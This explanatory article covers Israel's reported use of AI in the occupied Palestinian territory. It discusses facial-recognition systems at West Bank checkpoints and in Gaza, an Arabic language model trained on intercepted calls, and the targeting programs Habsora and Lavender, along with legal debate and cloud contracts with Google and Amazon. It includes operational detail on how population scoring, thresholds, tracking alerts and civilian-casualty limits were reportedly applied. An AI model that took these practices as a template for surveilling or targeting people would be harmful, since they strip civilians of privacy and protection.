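# Palestine in debates on AI targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons

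## How Israel monitors Palestinians with facial recognition and intercepted communications

Since about 2021, debates about military AI have drawn heavily on Israel's use of surveillance and targeting software in the occupied Palestinian territory, which consists of the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip. Israel captured this land in 1967. In the West Bank, the Palestinian Authority administers the main towns while the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) keep overall control. Israel has annexed East Jerusalem, a step most states reject. It withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, seized power there in 2007 and led the attack on southern Israel of 7 October 2023 that began the Gaza war. The State of Palestine, whose government is the Palestinian Authority, is a non-member observer at the United Nations. It may speak and submit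 documents but has no vote in the General Assembly.

Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications and builds software to analyse them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says the military reportedly uses such surveillance, together with AI, to help decide whom or what to attack in Gaza. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

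International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to verify a target and spare civilians. The law of occupation and human rights law apply more directly to a face scan at a turnstile, because the scan is not an attack. Israel has argued that the Fourth Geneva Convention, the core treaty on occupation, does not apply because the territory is disputed rather than occupied. The International Court of Justice and the UN's main bodies have rejected that argument, as Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) recounts.

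### Blue Wolf and the Wolf Pack database

Most of what the public knows about facial recognition in the West Bank first came from soldiers who had used it. In November 2021 The Washington Post (2021) interviewed two of them. It also had a screenshot of the app and the accounts that these two and four other recently discharged soldiers had given to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that opposes the occupation. All six spoke anonymously.

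They described a large database, Wolf Pack, that profiles virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. Amnesty International later reported that the profiles also include permits, licence plates and whether the person is wanted, and that the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence service, also shares and controls the information. Wolf Pack runs only on desktop computers in secure rooms, so a patrol that stopped someone had to call an operations room, where an operator looked the person up and told the soldiers whether to let them go or arrest them. According to Breaking the Silence, people often waited a very long time for the answer. Blue Wolf, a smartphone app linked to a pared-down version of the database, removed the need for this call by letting a soldier in the street photograph a face and see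 at once whether a record exists.

The app needed a large database of faces to be useful, and the army set out to expand it. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that patrols were ordered to collect ten faces and ten matches. He would greet a passer-by, ask for an identity card, type in the number, photograph the card and then photograph the person. Nobody refused, he said, because "they can't say no." He chose young men and left shopkeepers and old women alone. When he stopped women, he photographed only their cards.

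Another former soldier, whose unit also patrolled Hebron in 2020, gave The Washington Post a different account. He said that children tended to pose while older women often resisted, and that photographing people against their will had been traumatic for him. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Using Facial Recognition Surveillance in Palestinian City* quotes Ori Givati, the advocacy director of Breaking the Silence, who told the news agency AFP that patrols photographed every Palestinian they saw, "completely arbitrarily". The sergeant's account suggests that the practice depended a good deal on the commander.

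Units competed to take the most pictures, and the prizes included a night off. Most units collected hundreds a week, though one soldier said his superiors expected at least 1,500. The Post could establish only that the total was well into the thousands.

When a new photograph matched an existing profile, the phone flashed a colour. Yellow meant the soldier should detain the person, red meant an immediate arrest, and green meant the person could pass. This is about the best-attested detail of the system, supported by five soldiers and the screenshot. The sergeant said that before an arrest raid, soldiers would also enter a name and number into Blue Wolf to see the face of the man they were looking for.

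The IDF told the newspaper that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve life for Palestinians in the West Bank. It declined to discuss its operational capabilities and did not comment on concerns about facial recognition. The sergeant had heard the quality-of-life argument from his superiors and repeated it to his men, but he did not believe it. He thought the army wanted people in its system "for control". The IDF has not kept the app entirely secret. A June 2021 recruitment brochure invited soldiers to join a platoon that would turn them into "a Blue Wolf".

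One soldier told the Post that the photography drive had slowed by late 2021. OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022) summarises a later report, from March 2022, that soldiers were ordered to enter at least 50 Palestinians into the system per shift. The figure deserves little weight because the summary was machine-written from press coverage and does not represent the organisation's views. Soldiers certainly continued to use the technology in the field. The caption of a photograph published with Abraham (2025), *Israel Developing ChatGPT-like Tool That Weaponizes Surveillance of Palestinians*, describes a soldier scanning a Palestinian man's face during a West Bank raid on 17 January 2025.

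### Red Wolf at a Hebron checkpoint

In Hebron the army also scans faces at fixed points. A 1997 agreement split the city into H1, under the Palestinian Authority, and H2, under full Israeli control. Some 33,000 Palestinians and about 800 Israeli settlers live in H2. The Palestinians must pass through checkpoints to reach shops, schools, clinics and often their own homes, while settlers use other roads. At Checkpoint 56, on Shuhada Street, Amnesty International counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside of the barrier alone. In May 2023 Amnesty published the first detailed account of Red Wolf, the system behind such cameras.

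A soldier who operated Red Wolf described to Breaking the Silence what happens when a Palestinian enters a checkpoint. About ten cameras (ten or fifteen in the New Israel Fund's translation of the interview) photograph everyone who enters. The software compares the face with stored images and shows the result on the soldier's screen, sometimes before the person has produced an identity card. If the software does not yet recognize the face, the soldier types in the number on the card.

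If the colour that then appears is green, the soldier carries out a security check and presses a button that releases the turnstile. Yellow means the person is unidentified, and the soldier phones for instructions from the district liaison office of the Civil Administration, the military body that runs Palestinian civil affairs. Red means the person is wanted, and the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to make the arrest. In the version that Jordan News carried, yellow means soldiers should stop the person for questioning, which is closer to its meaning in Blue Wolf.

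Accounts differ most on what happens to people who are not in the database, and so on whether a missing record can keep someone from getting home. Amnesty's press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, says they "will be denied passage". The full report says only that the system "may" deny them entry, and adds that it enrols new faces without their knowledge or consent. A speaker on Democracy Now! described people held back while a soldier matches their card to the captured image. The soldier himself said that he had never really had a yellow signal, and attributed the signal to a computer bug. He turned back people who had no identity card.

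By contrast, Eyad, an H2 resident, told Amnesty that soldiers can simply say that a name is not in the database, and then "you're not allowed to pass through [to] your house". So soldiers probably do turn some residents away, but nobody outside the army can tell how often, or whether the software or the soldier causes the refusal.

Amnesty writes that soldiers train and optimise the recognition algorithm, but the soldier said that "teaching" the system meant attaching an identity number to a photograph. His battalion held a competition for who could enter the most new names. This enlarges the gallery of known faces but does not necessarily change the algorithm. Amnesty also warns that decisions about passage could become fully automatic. At this soldier's checkpoint a person still pressed the button, though it is hard to see what his judgement added once the screen had turned green or red.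 Two activists recalled that people used to get through because a soldier was bored or vaguely recognised them, and Issa Amro, a Hebron activist, said that crossings stop when the software fails.

Red Wolf also existed before 2022, the year to which Amnesty dates witnesses' encounters with the "new" system. The sergeant who described Blue Wolf had served in Hebron in 2020, and he compared the app to Red Wolf. The UN's humanitarian office had listed facial recognition at six of the city's checkpoints as of 2019.

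### How much weight Amnesty's report can bear

Amnesty's researchers did desk research from October 2021 and visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022. They interviewed 21 people, including seven Hebron residents. They also used testimony that Breaking the Silence had gathered from soldiers, including a commander and two officers who served in early 2022. Amnesty says two unrelated military sources corroborated the commander's description of Red Wolf. The researchers walked through parts of East Jerusalem with a GPS-enabled camera and found one or two surveillance cameras every five metres, many of them near sites of protest. The Israeli police run a separate network in the Old City, Mabat 2000, which is capable of facial recognition.

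Amnesty's researchers did not repeat the camera survey in Hebron, out of concern for their safety, and did not study the rest of the West Bank or Gaza. They could not identify the company behind the recognition software, and they inferred from the similarity of the records that Red Wolf draws on Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf. They chose not to speak to Israeli officials during the research, citing the risk of leaks and of harm to staff. Amnesty wrote to the Israeli government on 19 April 2023, about two weeks before publication, and received no answer in that time. Testimony from soldiers who operated the equipment is good evidence of how it works, but weak evidence of how often it blocks anyone's entry. The soldiers were few, and all of them reached Amnesty through one advocacy group.

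Under human rights law, a state may interfere with privacy only if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as security, and if the interference is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty concludes that using facial recognition to pick individuals out of a population always fails this test because it collects everyone's data without suspicion of anyone in particular. It adds that the databases in Hebron contain only Palestinians, and calls the result "automated apartheid".

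Israel denies all accusations of apartheid and says it needs the technology to keep its citizens safe. The IDF said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' routine activity, and that it could not discuss its capabilities, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The security concern is real. Palestinian attackers killed 19 Israelis in the first months of 2023, while Israeli forces killed at least 100 Palestinians. But because the IDF won't discuss its capabilities, outsiders have no facts, such as how many attackers the cameras have caught, to check whether the technology is necessary.

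### Screening people in Gaza after October 2023

Before the war, Israel monitored Hamas in Gaza by tapping phones, hacking networks, flying drones and questioning prisoners, but it did not use facial recognition there. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024), a New York Times article that draws on accounts from intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, reports that Unit 8200 first went through footage of the 7 October attack to list the Hamas members who took part. The military then brought in Corsight, a private Israeli company, and used its software to look for hostages and later for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups.

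Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and it wrongly linked some people to Hamas. To make up for this, officers uploaded a database of known persons to Google Photos, the free consumer service, and searched for the same faces in other images. One officer said Google Photos matched faces better than the alternatives, even when only a small part of a face was visible. The military kept Corsight because it could customise the product. Corsight declined to comment. Google replied that its service "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is true, but the officers had supplied the identities themselves.

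Soldiers carried facial recognition cameras into Gaza and set up checkpoints on the roads people were using to flee the fighting. According to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the UN's humanitarian office reported on 23 November 2023 that displaced people had to show their identity cards and undergo what looked like a face scan. One officer told Frenkel that the guidelines on whom to stop were deliberately broad. Interrogators asked prisoners to name people from their communities who they believed belonged to Hamas, and the military then searched for those people, hoping to gain more intelligence.

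The poet Mosab Abu Toha walked through such a checkpoint on 19 November 2023, carrying his three-year-old son. Soldiers called him out of the crowd. Half an hour later they called his name, blindfolded him and led him away. Three Israeli intelligence officials said cameras had scanned his face and an AI program had found him on a list of wanted persons. He was held for two days and, by his account, beaten. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that on his release the military told him his interrogation had been a "mistake". A later IDF statement did not use that word and said soldiers had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and "terror organizations" in Gaza. On the programme as a whole, the IDF again declined to discuss its capabilities and said it makes significant efforts to minimise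 harm to uninvolved people.

According to the officials, the software identified Abu Toha's face correctly, although people often cite his case as an error of facial recognition. If there was a mistake, someone had made it earlier, by putting his name on the list. Better cameras would reduce the false positives that the officer described, but they would only have identified Abu Toha faster. Three of the officials who spoke to The New York Times had a different objection, that the programme was a misuse of time and resources.

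Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* describes a November 2026 Guardian report, based on leaked documents and military sources, that the IDF moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for facial recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* calls the papers "alleged" IDF documents. The plan was to run the images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of the story, says it remains unclear whether the system went into operation and where all the pictures came from. The number of people pictured may be well below 3.5 million, since one person may appear many times. If the report is accurate, the military was trying out at least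 a third commercial product within months of the first.

### Unit 8200's Arabic language model

Besides recording Palestinians' movements with cameras, Israel intercepts their communications. Unit 8200 holds an enormous quantity of these, some of which it reportedly kept on Microsoft's cloud until 2025, and it has always struggled to find people to listen to them. In March 2025 +972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian jointly reported that the unit was building a large language model to process them. Such a model learns from a mass of text to predict which words come next, and can then summarise, translate and answer questions. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. It adds that Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who described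 himself as the project's leader, had also confirmed it in a little-noticed public lecture in 2024.

The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to the model behind ChatGPT, to use on its own offline system, and OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects. So the unit trained its own, with help from reservists who worked on language models in civilian life. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* specifies phone calls and text messages, and The Jerusalem Post adds that the data also covered Lebanese dialects. Most of the speakers would have been of no intelligence interest. An analyst has no use for a call in which someone says they are waiting outside the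 school, but a source described such calls as "gold" for a model learning how people talk.

The model was meant to power a chatbot that could answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. Some of the company's employees worked on the project as reservists. The model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and in March 2025 the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun using it.

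Smaller models already in use transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords, so a West Bank commander who knows no Arabic can read raw intelligence without waiting for the unit's linguists. One source described a model that picks out Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking", and the army has also used such models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. According to Yeni Akit's *Filistinlileri seslerinden takip ediyorlar! Peki ama nasıl?* (2026), a study published that year by Sarah Fathallah for 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, argues that Israeli systems turn recorded voices into biometric data and match them with other personal information. Yeni Akit is a Turkish newspaper openly hostile to Israel, so its summary of the study should be treated as a lead rather than a finding.

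A model of this kind can cast suspicion on the wrong person in several ways. It produces likely text, which can be false, and Goshen conceded that answers often make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called such models "guessing machines" and pointed to research showing that people tend to trust a tool more when they did not build it. A joke, a quotation or an angry remark can also look like a plan when read in translation and out of context.

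Even a very accurate model can produce mostly false positives when analysts use it to look for something rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a hypothetical population of three million are planning an attack, and that a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of them and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 of the planners and 29,970 other people, so about ten in eleven of its suspects would be innocent.

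Most of those errors would come to light if each arrest required evidence. But several of the intelligence sources said that in the West Bank a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six months in prison without charge or trial, on evidence the detainee may not see. They therefore worried less about accuracy than about scale. They said the lists of suspects keep growing and commanders choose from them: "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month." The IDF did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technological tools, "to ensure maximum accuracy of the intelligence information".

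## AI systems that generated targets in Gaza

Software that apparently draws on Israel's surveillance also proposes what and whom to bomb in Gaza. The IDF talked openly about such software for years before it became controversial. In May 2021 it fought Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, for eleven days in Operation Guardian of the Walls, which it called the first AI war. *The AI game changer*, Ahronheim's July 2021 article in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the IDF had put all its data on the armed groups on one platform, and that programs from Unit 8200 helped it find hundreds of new targets in Gaza during the fighting. A senior officer said this allowed the military "to continue to fight as long as it needs to".

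The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time. He said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 operation "this machine" produced 100 in a day. The Jewish Press (2024) quotes him as adding that the army attacked half of them. Taken literally, the comparison means a 730-fold increase. But "this machine" was the Targets Directorate, founded in 2019, which employs hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI, and he was comparing a day of war with a year that was mostly peaceful. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that he gave a much lower ratio at a military intelligence conference, where he said that a year's targets now took a month or two to produce, a six- to twelvefold increase.

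The pace of bombing did not jump in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) gives the number of targets Israel attacked in each campaign, from which daily rates can be calculated.

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
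| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told +972 that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the supply of targets did not run out. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets on file and produced some 150 more each day. This was only about a third of the number attacked each day, so much of the early bombing must have drawn on the existing files or on targets that soldiers found in other ways.

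### Habsora and the "power targets"

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF (2024) gives the fullest official description, last updated on 19 October 2026. Habsora combines separate datasets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group. The IDF lists satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and captured documents among the intelligence it uses to identify targets, but does not say which of these Habsora uses. An analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

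Seven current and former intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine described a much less thorough process. One called it a "mass assassination factory". He said that someone looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another, who had worked in the directorate, said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The sources said Habsora's recommendations included the private homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members.

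On 2 November 2023 the IDF said that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says that the tool cannot generate targets on its own. Both statements can be true if "target" meant a suggestion in 2023 and an approved objective later. But the speed the IDF claimed depends on how long analysts spend on each suggestion, and the IDF has never said how long that is.

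The early bombing also relied on "power targets", the army's term for high-rises, banks, universities and government offices. Sources who had worked on such strikes said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, and that planners could always find a floor with some connection to the group. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. It had struck nine in the whole 2021 operation. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force had hit entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, includes power targets among the targets Habsora identifies, but the category did not originate with AI. The army had publicly defined it in 2014, five years before it founded the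 directorate.

### Lavender's scores and the list of 37,000

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, revealed a second program, which rates people. His sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. A few months earlier, he had told Democracy Now! that the military censor vetted everything he published and that his knowledge was partial. The Guardian's parallel report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

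The officers said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and then used to find people with similar characteristics. Human Rights Watch found a similar tool in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, and believes it was Lavender or a closely related system. That tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm compares people the military already regards as members with a large group whose status is unknown, and identifies the features that distinguish the first group. Because the second group contains no confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how often the algorithm wrongly identifies a civilian as a member.

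Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender uses. Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, gave examples in a 2021 book about a very similar "target machine": being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. At least two of these signs would be unreliable in wartime. The fighting had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza within two months, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" during war. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He did not consider them militants, and he thought including them made the program more likely to select civilians.

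Officers also had to set a threshold, the score above which a person counted as a target, and the length of the list depended on it. The figure of 37,000 names, about one in sixty Gazans, was the peak, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. On days with too few targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the definition of a Hamas operative became so broad that the program flagged police officers and civil defence personnel.

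About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, officers still had to check only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not catch what he described as the most common mistake, which occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, brother or other man. B. still defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

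### What the numbers can and cannot show

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours, so ten analysts could have finished the whole list in less than three working days.

Neither calculation is an estimate of deaths. Chance variation in the sample is the smallest problem. If "several hundred" means a sample of 400, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 names. A bigger problem is that nobody has published the threshold used at the time of the check. If officers lowered it later, they added people with lower scores, among whom mistakes would be more common.

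It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza, so someone could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If 90 per cent of the full list were fighters, Lavender would have found 33,300 of them. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, puts Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 when the war began and Islamic Jihad at a few thousand, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Lavender would then have identified at least three quarters of the fighters in Gaza, most of them junior men whom Israel, according to B., had not routinely tracked. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the checkers used a looser definition or that the 90 per cent figure never applied to the whole list.

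The number of people actually attacked is not public either, and the officers' accounts of it conflict. B. said the army "took out thousands of people". Another officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If so, it ended at about the time the army reportedly began adopting the lists wholesale. A third officer said that tens of thousands of names were entered into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The 206-hour figure assumes that everyone worked as one officer did, but B. himself recalled that analysts did fuller checks at first.

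### "Where's Daddy?" and the limits on civilian deaths

Once someone was on the list, the army used other programs to detect when he came home. One program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when a target entered his family's house, according to Abraham. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because a home was easier to find than a fighter on the move. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm any other technical details. It argues that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building. Abraham's sources said the target was sometimes not inside when the bomb fell.

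Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It had previously accepted none for men of that rank. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. The numbers were far larger for senior commanders. B. knew beforehand that a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 would kill more than 100 civilians. The officers also said the army saved expensive bombs by using unguided ones on junior militants, which brought down whole houses.

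The casualty limits have better support than most of Abraham's findings. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The military also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, according to Country News's summary of the investigation. The IDF replied that its forces had fought lawfully throughout, according to Daily Sabah.

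The two reports differ. Authority to approve strikes that may kill 20 people does not by itself excuse an officer from weighing whether a particular strike is worth those deaths, but Abraham's sources said nobody did this for junior targets.

### The IDF's denial

In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" to produce up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, and is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. It said commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not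 by category, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive.

The IDF added that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In its longer account, the IDF says that a person can never be targeted solely because they are in the database, and that the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them. It says the claims that its tools select targets autonomously and that it uses them in breach of international law are "completely false".

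UPI (2024) questioned whether calling the system a "database" makes much difference. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets. The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In the 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. If that machine was not Lavender, the military had another system that made the kind of prediction it denies making.

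The IDF describes its rules for the human check, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts may be accurate. Only strike files and review logs could show how often practice departed from the rules, and the IDF has not released them.

### Whether the tools are lawful

Human Rights Watch does not regard Habsora or Lavender as autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack separately. It objects to how they sort people, because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. Lavender instead rates a whole population for suspicion, using criteria that an algorithm derived and that users can't check. People also tend to trust such outputs too much, even when other evidence contradicts them. Human Rights Watch concludes that if soldiers acted on the recommendations without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians, they violated the laws of war and may have committed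 war crimes. It says it could not document when and where the military used the tools.

Schmitt answers that the tools are not inherently unlawful. He argues that analysts with more intelligence than they can read will overlook some of it, so software that gathers everything known about a building or a person should reduce mistakes. He suggests that failing to use it might, in some circumstances, breach the duty of precaution. He thinks criticism of the 20-second check ignores the other steps in targeting. But he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tools, and he finds reports that analysts accept the tools' output without further assessment "especially troubling".

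So both would condemn what Abraham's sources described, but they disagree about whether it happened and whether software of this kind makes people more likely to do it. On the reported facts, Schmitt's other steps offer little protection. B. said his 20-second check was followed by an estimate of collateral damage, which concerns the people around the target and would not reveal that the target himself was a civilian with a militant's old phone. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argued in a 2025 piece for the Lieber Institute that checking only a target's sex can never satisfy the rule of distinction, even if officers did it only occasionally.

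By Schmitt's standard, however, the law requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a person is a lawful target, not certainty. A defender of Lavender could argue that its 90 per cent accuracy provides those grounds, but that figure was an average over a sample. It is weak evidence about a particular man just above the threshold, where errors are most likely. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that analysts and commanders must understand how a model arrived at both the target and its level of certainty. An officer cannot understand this by checking only whether a voice is male.

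More recent scholarship has concentrated on how software shapes human targeting decisions. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such systems assist commanders without influencing them. Andersin adds that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgement. Sylvia (2025) concludes that the IDF has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, but notes that the IDF has given no access to the systems. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask which of the programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors would be accountable for an unlawful strike, and find the question hard to settle under existing law. These works develop the legal argument, but they still depend largely on press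 reports from 2023 and 2024 for what happened inside the targeting rooms.

### The software and the rules of attack

One of Abraham's sources, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and ten of the men marked as members were in fact civilians, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. Flawless software would spare those ten men and the 100 people at home with them, but the other 900 civilians would still die. In this example, most of the harm comes from human decisions to target every member regardless of rank, to bomb him at home and to accept ten other deaths.

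Those decisions, though, depended on a long list of targets. Before the war, officers had to establish that a man was a senior militant, find his address and learn when he was there. They could do this for a few dozen people, but hardly for thousands of junior men within weeks. The software helped determine how many strikes were possible, and the number of civilians killed in each depended largely on the rules. Abraham blames the combination of rules and software, and told Democracy Now! that the bombing policy was "extremely permissive".

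The 2021 operation suggests that the army's rules mattered more than its software. Israel already had Habsora, and Unit 8200 had used its people-finding machine to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. But the army required high-rises to be empty before it bombed them, and it did not regularly mark the homes of junior members as targets. It dropped both restraints after 7 October. The officers who told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior members had stopped cited American pressure, a need to save bombs, and the damage or destruction of most homes in Gaza, but none mentioned the error rate.

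## Technology companies and online platforms

The IDF built Habsora and Lavender itself, but it buys storage, computing power and AI models from American companies. At a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the head of its central computing unit, explained that the army's own systems ran out of capacity when the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, so it turned to commercial suppliers. She said these suppliers brought "very significant operational effectiveness". The logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure appeared on the screen behind her, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. Customers of such cloud platforms keep data and run software in the supplier's data centres instead of their own.

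### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years. When *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* appeared, neither the companies nor Israel had described the specific capabilities on offer. Google said in the article that Nimbus serves ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education" and is not directed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

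On 16 April 2024, a group called No Tech for Apartheid protested against Google's Israel contract at the company's offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) report that the sit-ins in New York and California lasted nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine employees, and Google dismissed 28 the next day. According to The Daily Beast's *Google Fires 28 Employees Who Protested Israel Contract*, Google's head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote to all staff that the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the group called the dismissals illegal and said no executive had responded to its concerns in three years.

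Contract documents published later that year support the protesters on one point. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites a 63-page overview from the Israeli government's procurement website, which says that "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the two companies' usual terms and that the government may use any service in their catalogues in any way. A Google lawyer had warned executives in December 2020 that, if the company won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Yet in October 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees that the company's ordinary terms and acceptable use policy applied. Google has not explained the discrepancy, and Israel's Finance Ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential. Google's phrase "not directed at" may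 still be accurate, because it describes the contract's purpose, not what the customer may do under it.

In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published more of the terms, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. They reported that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks the companies' rules, and would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties if they did. Israeli officials wanted this clause because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to withdraw.

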